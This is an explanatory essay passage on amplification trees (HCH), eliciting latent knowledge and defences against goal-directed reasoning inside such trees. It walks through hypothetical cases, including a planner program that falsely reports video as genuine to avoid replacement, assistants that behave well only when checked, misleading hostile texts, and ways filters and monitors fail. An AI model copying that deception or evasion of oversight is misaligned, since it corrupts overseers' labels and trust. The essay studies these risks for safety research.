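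The base case requires H to know everything A[0] knows. Choosing an A[0] that is less capable than H doesn't guarantee this, because a weak model may still know something that no person does. A small network trained on protein shapes couldn't hold a conversation, but it might have picked up regularities that biologists have never noticed. So A[0] has to be a model whose knowledge H can check. A large language model would be a poor choice, since it has read more than any person could.

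The induction isn't circular, but it assumes that distillation never teaches an assistant something its overseers don't know. If it did, the overseers would face the original problem of finding out what the assistant knows.

Christiano and colleagues could fairly assume honest assistants when arguing that amplification fails, but an argument that it works would be circular if it assumed the same. Christiano told Filan that he is wary of any sub-problem that assumes part of an algorithm already works, because researchers tend to push most of the difficulty into that part. He prefers to make assumptions about the environment, for example that no single decision can do great harm. If that is true and the reward is good, developers can correct the system's mistakes by retraining it.

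### Back to square one

Imitative generalisation might give people an accurate model that contains nothing they recognise as a diamond. Christiano and colleagues say this brings them back to "square one". The people in the tree can't match the new model's parts to human concepts, which is the same problem the developers had with the predictor. The problem hasn't become any smaller, so the step fails the test for a legitimate recursion.

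Asking the model what its parts mean doesn't help. Christiano gave Filan the example of a system that represents the world as atoms bouncing around. It can easily find the action that leaves the fewest atoms in a room, and it can talk about cats because it can predict what people say about them. But if its owner asks for a future in which people are happy, it may pick one in which a camera shows happy people.

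People could study the model's internals directly. In an easy case, a single neuron tracks the diamond, and researchers can confirm this from its connections to other neurons. In the hardest cases, the translation is more complicated than the predictor itself, and a reporter can easily fabricate whatever structure the researchers are looking for. Researchers would need rules for choosing between rival interpretations. Christiano and colleagues point out that a full statement of those rules would already be a plausible solution to the problem of latent knowledge. People would still have to discover the rules, even if the tree could apply them.

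The tree might make legitimate progress by matching the model's variables a few at a time. Say the model has 1,000 variables and people recognise 50 of them, perhaps the ones that most directly determine the camera's picture. Those 50 might help people recognise another 30, for instance as the causes of changes in the first group. Each step reduces the problem, from 1,000 unmatched variables to 950 and then 920. The process stalls if the variables people understand stop helping them recognise the rest. If it stalls before they identify the variables that represent the diamond, it's useless for guarding the vault.

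### Stronger tools inside the tree

Suppose the people in the tree want to know whether some odd sequence of operations could corrupt the camera's memory. They could reason it out in steps they all understand, but that might take far more computation than the predictor used. Or they could train a network on measurements of transistors, as a laboratory would. The network might soon predict the corruption very well without anyone knowing how. If it has also learned something else that matters to the vault, they will have to extract that knowledge too.

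A tree limited to steps people can follow may not be enough to understand the predictor, but using stronger reasoning may bring back the original problem. Christiano and colleagues say that one reason to study latent knowledge is to learn when schemes such as debate can safely solve a subtask by end-to-end training, which rewards a model for its results without checking how it reaches them.

The dilemma is less severe where people can check a tool's results. If a search program factors 8,051 as 83 × 97, anyone can check the answer by multiplying, without knowing how the program found it. The dilemma is also less severe if the tool is narrow. A network trained only on transistors contains nothing about who has the diamond, and engineers might recognise much of what it has learned. Getting its knowledge out would then be a smaller problem than the one the tree started with. Christiano and colleagues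 mention the hope that developers will need gradient descent only for narrow models like this. They set it aside because it is unclear how people would combine such models, or how narrow the models must be to be safe. If the tree has to train a model as broad as the predictor, getting that model's knowledge out is no smaller a problem than the original one.

A tree might also be useful without being able to answer every question. Some optimists expect that weaker AI systems that break their work into pieces people understand will be enough to help people find a better way to align stronger ones. Their plan depends on a tree that could do good alignment research even if it were too weak to understand the SmartVault predictor. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested couldn't do open-ended research alone, but in a tree, people would help at every step.

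### When the predictor trains a model of its own

The predictor may also use stronger tools. Christiano and colleagues consider a predictor that works out what objects are in a scene and then trains a small model to simulate them faster. For example, if a thief brings a drone of an unfamiliar design, the predictor could use the first minute of video to learn an inner model of how it flies, then build a different inner model for the next thief's drone. The reporter has learned one translation from the predictor's variables to human concepts. That translation can't cover an inner model that didn't exist during training, so each inner model needs its own inner reporter.

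This needn't take much extra compute. The predictor already solves a learning problem for each video, so if the developers' method adds 10% to the compute needed to train a model, it should add about 10% here too.

The harder problem is getting the outer reporter to use that method. Its training rewards answers that people accept, and the outer reporter can produce those by training the inner reporter to say whatever a human would say. Christiano and colleagues call this a meta-human-simulator. The developers know why plain training isn't good enough, but rewarding the outer reporter only for accepted answers gives it no incentive to use a better method.

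In another of their examples, the predictor tries to make a better prediction by using an inner model to decide what to write on a scratchpad, which could be pen and paper. This splits the problem into two smaller ones. The inner model may contain information that the predictor doesn't output, and so may the procedure that the predictor carries out on the scratchpad, if that procedure learns as it runs.

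Having more problems is fine if they shrink fast enough. Let T(*s*) be the work needed for a model of size *s*. If each part is half the size of the whole, and separating the parts takes work in proportion to *s*, then

T(*s*) = 2T(*s*/2) + *cs*

If each split halves the model, a model 1,024 times the size of the base case needs ten rounds of splitting and leaves 1,024 base cases. If each split produces two parts that are only one unit smaller than the whole, the process leaves 2¹⁰²³ base cases, a number with 308 digits. That recursion would end in principle, but nobody could run it. It isn't known how fast the parts of a real model would shrink, and Christiano and colleagues expect a realistic AI to contain a fuzzy mess of many inner models.

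The base case is a predictor that contains no learners and only does inference in an unfamiliar Bayes net. Nobody can solve this case yet, so the recursion fails the test for now. Christiano and colleagues chose to work on the base case first because they could study it on its own and could hardly study the recursion without it. They didn't know whether it made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

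A smaller model also isn't always closer to the base case. The procedure on the scratchpad could be a new kind of AI that the predictor has designed. It would use less computation than the whole predictor, but a method designed for networks trained by gradient descent might not work on it. Christiano and colleagues leave such inventions to future people and AI systems, and ask only that today's AI be motivated to align whatever it builds. That may be the most anyone can do in advance, but it depends on each generation solving the next one's problem in time.

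### Getting at the inner model

Christiano and colleagues tentatively suggest making the recursion work with imitative generalisation, which might show people the inner learner. Training would search for information that helps people answer questions, and the most useful information might be the drone model's location in the predictor. People could then apply the developers' method to the drone model themselves, and the outer reporter would learn from their answers. Learning to find the drone model should be easier than training a reporter for it, because training the reporter requires finding the model first.

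With the scratchpad, people assisted by amplification would use the inner model themselves, so the developers would no longer need the outer model that had been using it. Removing this layer reduces the problem, but the approach works only if assisted humans can use the inner model as well as the outer model did, which is what critics of amplification doubt.

Developers could instead ask for a certificate, evidence that an answer is good. For example, if *f* is the fastest function that answers a wide range of questions well, that is some reason to trust its answer to a new question. The outer reporter could provide similar evidence by searching for the fastest inner reporter. A certificate would break the circle if people could check it without trusting the model that produced it, as they can with the factors of 8,051. But to check that *f* is the fastest, they would have to rule out every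 faster function. Also, when the predictor is very large, the fastest function might be a human simulator.

Finally, the developers could change nothing and hope that whatever makes the outer reporter honest also makes the inner one honest. Suppose they penalise reporters for relying on variables that the predictor computes late. If training the inner reporter takes a million runs of the drone model and answering a question takes one more, stopping that last run halfway saves less than a millionth of the computation, so the penalty would hardly affect the inner reporter. Christiano and colleagues don't find this approach particularly plausible for any of the rules they consider. With the scratchpad, they also worry that a powerful model could tell which situations might appear in training and behave well only in those, which would not include undetectable tampering.

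Showing the inner learner to people seems the most promising of these ideas. It is also the only one Christiano and colleagues are confident would leave an AI motivated to align new kinds of AI. But it depends the most on assisted humans, so it can't count as independent support for the tree.

### A chain of future selves

In the tree, deliberation helps developers find out what a model knows. Christiano and colleagues also propose the reverse, in which people deliberate using knowledge that developers have already elicited. Suppose someone has an honest reporter that can answer only plain factual questions, and wants an AI to act well over decades. They can't judge whether a distant future is good, and the reporter can't answer that question either.

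The owner can judge the next 24 hours, though. If the AI predicts one version of the owner who misses a meal tomorrow and another who gets fed, the owner would rather hand decisions to the fed one, H₁. H₁ then picks a person to trust, H₂, who picks H₃, and so on. Since H₁ doesn't exist yet, the AI has to predict whom H₁ would pick. After many steps, the AI takes the action that the last person in the chain would like best. The people in the chain will usually be future versions of the owner, but any of them can choose somebody wiser.

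If each link covers a day, ten years needs about 3,650 links. If each choice has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going badly wrong, the chain stays on course with probability

(1 − 1/10,000)^3,650 ≈ 0.69

Christiano and colleagues accept this kind of risk because everyone already takes it when they make choices that affect who they will be tomorrow and hope to end up with good judgment. The AI mostly has to keep people safe and preserve their options until they decide what they want, and it doesn't have to predict the last delegate's opinions in any detail to do that.

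The owner needs the reporter at every link, because the predicted video may show a healthy H₁ when the camera is really pointing at a recording. Two AI systems could debate which person deserves the owner's trust, but they would have to support their predictions with the reporter's answers. Christiano and colleagues say that such a debate "bottoms out" in elicited knowledge.

So developers may need deliberation to train the reporter, while the people deliberating may need that reporter's help. This circularity is harmless if the two kinds of deliberation concern different questions. Using the tree to label videos of the diamond doesn't require knowing what the owner will want in ten years. A reporter trained on those labels can then tell the owner whether H₁ is really safe. Developers could also repeat the process, using each reporter to help people label harder cases for the next. Every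 label would then depend only on earlier reporters, and the first reporter would depend only on cases that people can judge unaided.

Subtle manipulation makes it harder to keep the questions separate. In one example, a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips chooses a ten-second advert for the owner to watch. Five years later, the owner decides to spend their life making paperclips. No single day looks bad, so factual answers about each day would not reveal the problem. The developers could try to train the reporter to say whether the owner's new values are genuine, but they would need labels for that question, and the wiser delegates who might supply them are at the far end of the chain of delegates.

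Christiano and colleagues would compare possible futures instead. The owner doesn't care which of many adverts they see, and in almost all the futures where they see a different one, they think the paperclips are a bad idea. The AI can use this majority judgment without identifying the manipulation. But the majority can also be wrong. If most unfamiliar atmospheres slowly drove people mad, most of the possible futures would contain mad people, so the AI also has to give extra weight to the conditions people are adapted to.

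The scheme would be viciously circular if the reporter and the delegates were checked only against each other. Suppose the reporter is a human simulator, and the developers test it by asking the delegates whether it is honest. The reporter says H₁ is safe because H₁ looks safe on camera. The H₁ in the recording says the reporter is honest and picks an H₂ who agrees. These answers would all be consistent even if the real owner were dead.

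## Could goal-directed reasoning inside the tree take over?

The wrong answers discussed so far come from ignorance, mistakes or bad training. The tree could also give a wrong answer because something inside it is steering towards one, a possibility Christiano examines in *Universality and consequentialism within HCH* (2019). In this literature, a consequentialist is anything that picks its outputs for their effects, and the word has nothing to do with ethics. An internal consequentialist is one that arises inside the tree and pursues a goal that nobody gave it.

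The tree's reasoning could be directed at a goal that none of the people in it share, just as the man in Searle's Chinese room can produce answers in Chinese without understanding the language. If thousands of clerks worked through a chess program by hand, they would produce moves aimed at checkmate even if they all thought they were doing accounting.

The danger grows with the size of the tree. The SmartVault tree has 19,531 people, but a tree that also branches into five sub-questions at each level and extends 143 levels below the root has more than 10¹⁰⁰. The ideal version of HCH has no upper limit on its size. Christiano worries that selection among the ideas of 10¹⁰⁰ people would be much stronger than the natural selection that produced human beings, who have goals of their own.

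### Trial and error

Suppose a person in the tree needs a program that can tell genuine video from faked video. Designing one would take too long, so they run a search that tests ten million candidate programs on 1,000 old clips and keeps the best. 100 candidates get every clip right. Ninety of them look for flaws in the picture. The other ten contain a planner, which works out what answers will keep it in use and gives those. On the old clips these are the correct answers, so the test can't distinguish these ten programs from the other 90. Someone who picks one of the 100 at random has a 10% chance of getting one that contains a planner.

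For this to happen, the search has to be wide. If one program in a million is a planner that does well on the clips, a person who tries only 100 programs will find one in about one search out of 10,000. The planner must also do as well as the simple detectors despite the extra work of planning, so a strict limit on running time would favour the detectors. People higher up the tree also have to rely on the program in a case that the clips didn't cover.

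### Ideas that make people repeat them

An idea can spread up the tree just because people who read it pass it on, whether or not it is true. Suppose that one person in 10,000 at the bottom of the tree happens to write such a message. Anyone who finds it in at least one of their five answers includes it in their own answer with probability *r*. If *p* is the chance that an answer at one level contains the message, the chance at the next level up is

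*r*(1 − (1 − *p*)⁵) ≈ 5*rp* when *p* is small

The message becomes more common from level to level if *r* is above 1/5, and dies out if *r* is below it.

| Chance that a reader passes the message on | Root answer contains it, six levels | Root answer contains it, ten levels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 640,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 20% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 2.4% | 38% |
| 100% | 79% | Almost certain |

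In an ordinary organisation, any given idea will fail to persuade some people. Everyone in the tree is the same person, though, so an argument that persuades H at the bottom will probably persuade H at the next level too. For a given message, *r* is therefore likely to be close to either 0 or 1.

One commenter on HCH thought the ideas most likely to survive would be those that copies of H restore just by thinking naturally, even after an earlier copy garbles them. Such ideas would probably look like exaggerated versions of ordinary human thinking, and nobody would need to design them. Wentworth adds that even well-meaning people tend to leave out evidence against their own answers, which makes the answers more persuasive, so they spread further through the tree.

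Frequent experiments would weed out many of these ideas, because someone can disprove a false claim about the scale under the pedestal by weighing something. But experiments help least with the questions developers want the tree for, such as whether an undetectable theft has taken place. Ought's relay offers a little evidence from real people. One wrong line of code probably survived in a chain of 41 programmers, although it had no persuasive power and everyone wanted the program to work. That shows how hard it can be to remove a bad message, but the relay was far too small to select for messages that spread well.

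### Text that misleads its reader

Political and religious writing has changed what people want throughout history, though usually at book length. In a hypothetical case that is more worrying for a tree, a person runs a powerful theorem prover to check a model of the world, and it returns a valid proof that somebody will simulate and torture many copies of that person unless the person follows instructions in the proof. Nobody is known to have met a convincing threat of this kind, but people have read only a tiny fraction of possible texts, and a large tree would explore far more of them.

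A hostile text has to exist, and something has to find it. The tree could find one by accident, which is probably rare, or receive one from outside. In a discussion of HCH, a reader suggested that a rival AI could search for a message that looks innocent but causes trouble when the tree processes it.

The vault's search for plans is a third source of hostile text, and this text has no author. If the tree rates the plans, and one plan's records happen to contain words that mislead H into rating that plan highest, the search will keep it.

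The text can affect the root answer without being passed up the tree. A person at the bottom who has read it can give a different answer about command 212, and everyone above will treat that answer as an ordinary fact.

### Assistants that learn a goal in training

Distillation is a kind of search, so a trained assistant could acquire a goal in much the same way as the video-checking program. To take over, the goal would have to produce good answers during training and then different ones in a situation that training didn't include. An assistant can reach the root much more easily than an idea can, because in the practical scheme the same assistant answers all five of the root person's sub-questions, and its answers reach that person without passing through anyone independent.

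A takeover could also outlast the process that caused it, as Hubinger's example of distillation in *Nuances with ascription universality* suggests. A planner that controls the tree can choose the answers that the next assistant learns, and that assistant may then carry out the plan without doing any planning of its own.

Christiano's remedy for hidden goals is adversarial training. A second system looks for situations in which the assistant would misbehave, and developers train the assistant on those situations. This method fails if the assistant behaves well until somebody factors RSA-2048, because the second system can't factor the number and so can't produce that situation. Christiano would therefore let the second system describe a situation without producing it, such as "the assistant has just seen the correct factors". He calls these descriptions pseudo-inputs. They need limits, because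 a description such as "the assistant is killing everyone" already includes the misbehavior, so no assistant could behave acceptably in that situation.

The method also needs good tools for seeing inside the assistant, and repeated training can make those tools less useful. If an assistant could fail in 100 ways and the tools reveal 90 of them, then after developers train those 90 away, the tools will show no problems even though 10 remain. Christiano makes this point in a passage that *low vs high stakes alignment* quotes, and concludes that developers would need a great deal of faith in their methods before relying on this one.

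Paul Christiano is nevertheless optimistic about this family of methods, while MIRI is pessimistic, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*. He thinks that if people tried, they could breed animals somewhat smarter than humans that were also friendly and docile. The comparison shows that selection needn't favour hostility. But a breeder can see how an animal treats people, whereas the most worrying assistant behaves well whenever somebody is checking.

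### From a sub-question to the root answer

A takeover can begin with one reasonable decision near the bottom of the tree. The root question is again whether the last minute of the video shows what is really in the vault, and one of the five sub-questions is about signs of a copy.

1. The copy of H who gets this sub-question asks another copy for a program that can spot faked video.
2. The second copy searches ten million candidates, finds the 100 with perfect scores and happens to pick a planner whose goal is to stay in use.
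3. The first copy gives the program the video and the vault's records. The planner works out that a report of tampering would lead the owner to replace the camera system, along with the program that checks it. It reports that the video is genuine, and adds that the scale always cuts out for two seconds when the image processor restarts.
4. The first copy passes both statements up, and mentions the program's perfect record on 1,000 clips.
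5. The root person has learned from other sub-questions that command 212 restarted the image processor, and that the scale gave no reading for the same two seconds. This coincidence would have been suspicious, but now it has an explanation. The root person answers that the video shows what is in the vault.

The diamond is gone, and the false answer becomes a label for training the reporter. Everyone acted in good faith and roughly sensibly. One more question, asking whether the scale really cuts out at every restart, would have exposed the program. But the root person had already used all five questions, and the person who received the program's report had no reason to doubt it.

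The case depends on the planner understanding a lot about the vault and its owner. A program that sees only pixels couldn't have invented the excuse about the scale, so limiting the inputs gives some protection. It also makes the program less useful, because a detector that receives the processor's restart times would be better at finding real tampering.

### Agents inside a method of prediction

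Christiano has made a similar argument about the Solomonoff prior, an idealised way of predicting what comes next. The method takes every program whose output matches the observations so far and gives each a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits, so shorter programs count for more. Its prediction is their weighted vote.

Some of these programs simulate whole universes, and some of those universes contain intelligent life. A civilisation there might work out that people elsewhere use this method to make decisions. It could then arrange for its universe's output to match what those people have seen, and change the output when an important decision depends on it. Imagine that the honest program, which contains the laws of physics and the location of the vault's camera, takes 500 bits, and that the program containing the scheming civilisation takes 450. Then the scheming program's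 advantage is

2^(−450) / 2^(−500) = 2⁵⁰ ≈ 10¹⁵

Both programs have predicted every picture correctly so far, so the evidence can't reduce the scheming program's enormous advantage. If the scheming program took 550 bits instead, the honest one would have that advantage. The argument therefore depends on whether a universe with schemers in it gives a shorter description, for instance because its inhabitants can choose an important camera to imitate without the program specifying which one.

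*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* gives a version of the argument with two worlds, Predictoria and Adversaria. Civilisations like Adversaria run so many simulations of Predictoria that the simulations outweigh the real Predictoria in its inhabitants' predictions. People in Predictoria should then expect the laws of physics to break down at any moment, perhaps in many different ways at once, since different simulators want different things.

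Trial and error is the closest parallel to the tree. In both cases, a wide search includes reasoners with their own goals, and we can't distinguish them from honest predictors by their success on past data. Imitative generalisation, which searches for the picture of the world that best predicts what the camera shows, would be vulnerable to the same problem.

The tree is safer in one respect, because it contains only what people ask for, find or pass on, whereas the Solomonoff prior includes every program. People can also reject a program that looks suspicious, while the prior weights programs only by length and fit. No computer can run Solomonoff induction in full, and in a reply to *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, a sceptical reader points out that a real machine would have to use an approximation, to which the malign prior argument may or may not apply. The same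 reader suspects that the argument would fail if made precise.

The tree is more vulnerable in another respect, because a planner inside it can read the question, whereas the scheming civilisation has to guess, from another universe, who is making predictions and what they care about.

Christiano hopes to use the tree to protect other prediction methods from this problem. A malicious hypothesis knows its own goals, so a tree that knows everything the hypothesis knows could recognise and reject it. Alternatively, the tree could supply better starting probabilities than the malicious hypotheses have, so its predictions would beat theirs. Both ideas require the tree itself to be free of malicious reasoning.

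### Using the tree to check the tree

Christiano's main defence relies on epistemic dominance, which would mean that the tree already takes into account whatever a process inside it knows. The planner in the SmartVault case expected its excuse to work because nobody would check the scale's history, and a tree that also knew this could stop the planner.

To apply the idea, Christiano defines a filter that runs after the tree has produced an answer. The filter looks for the strongest argument that something in the full transcript of questions and answers is wrong, then decides whether, given this argument, people should treat the transcript as unsafe. It does this three times, and if the majority verdict is "unsafe", the tree returns a blank symbol instead of an answer. People in the original tree trust the answers they get from below, whereas the filter treats all of them as suspect. The filter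 uses a tree of its own, in which every answer must pass the same kind of check.

Let ε be the chance that an internal consequentialist takes over a tree of a certain size. If a check needs a tree *k* times as large, the chance of a takeover there is about *k*ε, and the chance that at least two of the three checks fail is about

3(*k*ε)²

With ε at 1 in 10,000 and *k* at 10, this is 3 in a million. With *k* at 100, it is 3 in 10,000, and the filter is less trustworthy than the tree it is checking. The two are equally trustworthy when *k* is about 58. The filter also requires many more consultations. For the SmartVault tree, three checks with a *k* of 10 would need 585,930, not counting any checks of the answers to the sub-questions.

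Voting works better here than for ordinary answers, because the only verdicts are "safe" and "unsafe", so honest voters don't split between several good answers. But the calculation assumes that takeovers happen at random. If a particular text always misleads H, it may mislead all three checks when they read the transcript. For this harder case, Christiano hopes that the hostile process occupies only a small part of the computation, so that a tree too small for it to take over could still recognise it. A sympathetic reader who summarised the argument had trouble following this step, and wanted a concrete example of a malicious process running on top of people who only ever see safe messages.

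The defence fails if the tree isn't universal, and nobody has shown that it is. Without universality, a process built from reasoning that people can't follow could know why its trick will work when the filter doesn't.

### Giving each person less to read

Security amplification aims to make it harder to find questions that cause failure every time, whereas reliability amplification deals with failures that happen at random. Suppose one question in a billion misleads H. A search through a billion questions will probably find one. Now suppose the scheme divides each question between two copies of H who see different parts, and an attack works only if it misleads both. If their weaknesses were independent, only one question in 10¹⁸ would work, and the search would have to be a billion times longer. Because they are copies, their weaknesses will overlap, and the real improvement would be smaller.

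One safeguard is to limit how much each person reads, because a short message has less room for a persuasive argument. William Saunders reported in 2018 that Christiano thought messages were reliably safe only up to about six common words. A vocabulary of 10,000 common words allows 10²⁴ six-word sequences, too many to check, so the limit relies on the intuition that hardly anyone has ever changed their values because of six words.

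A six-word limit is also too short for most of the SmartVault tree. The root question has 14 words, and the answer "Command 212 restarted the image processor for two seconds" has nine. People could handle longer texts by using pointers and examining a little at a time, but a 500-word page of the manual would take 84 people just to read. Somebody would then have to work out what the page means from their short replies. The judges in Ought's film-review experiment had this kind of problem when the evidence about the "kids" was scattered across a page. The restriction also takes away most of what an experienced person gains by looking at a whole problem at once.

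Limiting how much each person reads has two further weaknesses. A hostile argument can be split across several messages, since the first only has to make its reader ask for the next. And people who each see very little are more like the clerks running the chess program. They aren't misled, but none of them sees enough to notice what the messages do together.

The million-step Tower of Hanoi run is encouraging evidence that keeping tasks very narrow can stop mistakes from spreading. But it used models, not humans in a tree, and the model calls had no chance to persuade each other. It therefore provides little evidence about a tree whose members have to discuss what a strange reading means.

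Christiano expects defences to gain on accidental dangers as the tree grows, because a designed defence should make better use of extra computation than a danger that arises by chance. This argument is reasonable for ideas that spread by accident, but weaker against a rival's AI or the vault's own search, since both use their computation to find whatever gets past the defences.

### Refusing what nobody understands

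Developers could also give H a rulebook. It might forbid open-ended searches through programs and tell H to answer "I can't examine this safely" when a question looks dangerous. The rule against searches would have stopped the planner in the SmartVault case. If people refused one question in a thousand, about 20 of the tree's 19,531 questions would go unanswered. The tree could probably still work if those questions were spread at random, but people would tend to refuse questions about unfamiliar methods and strange evidence, where answers are most likely to be needed.

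In the 80,000 Hours interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano imagines an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with physics that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see whether it works, or refuse it and permanently give up many things their AI could do. Refusal is easier to accept if the tree only has to guard one vault or help with the next stage of alignment research.

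A rulebook might also forbid political questions, because people reason badly about them, and decision theory, because it might uncover threats. One critic asked whether this meant giving up AI's help with moral and social progress. A defender of the rulebook accepted that it did, at least until a better system was ready.

The rulebook has a deeper problem, which a commenter illustrated with a deliberately silly example. Someone asks the tree for the capital of France, and H knows that answering "42" will save the world and any other answer will destroy it. A good person would answer "42", and so would a faithful copy of that person, even though that means ignoring the question and steering the outcome. In a less silly case, H might decide that the people asking are making a terrible mistake and that there is no time to persuade them honestly.

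Developers could train H's copies on examples where H always keeps to the rules. But those examples may never include a case where H has a strong reason to break them, and the trained models might either keep or break the rules when one arises. Checking that every answer addresses its question wouldn't remove the motive, since H could still choose the wording of a permitted answer for its effects. The rulebook also conflicts with the argument for trusting the tree, which is that it does what H would do, because the rulebook works only if the tree keeps to the rules even when H would not.
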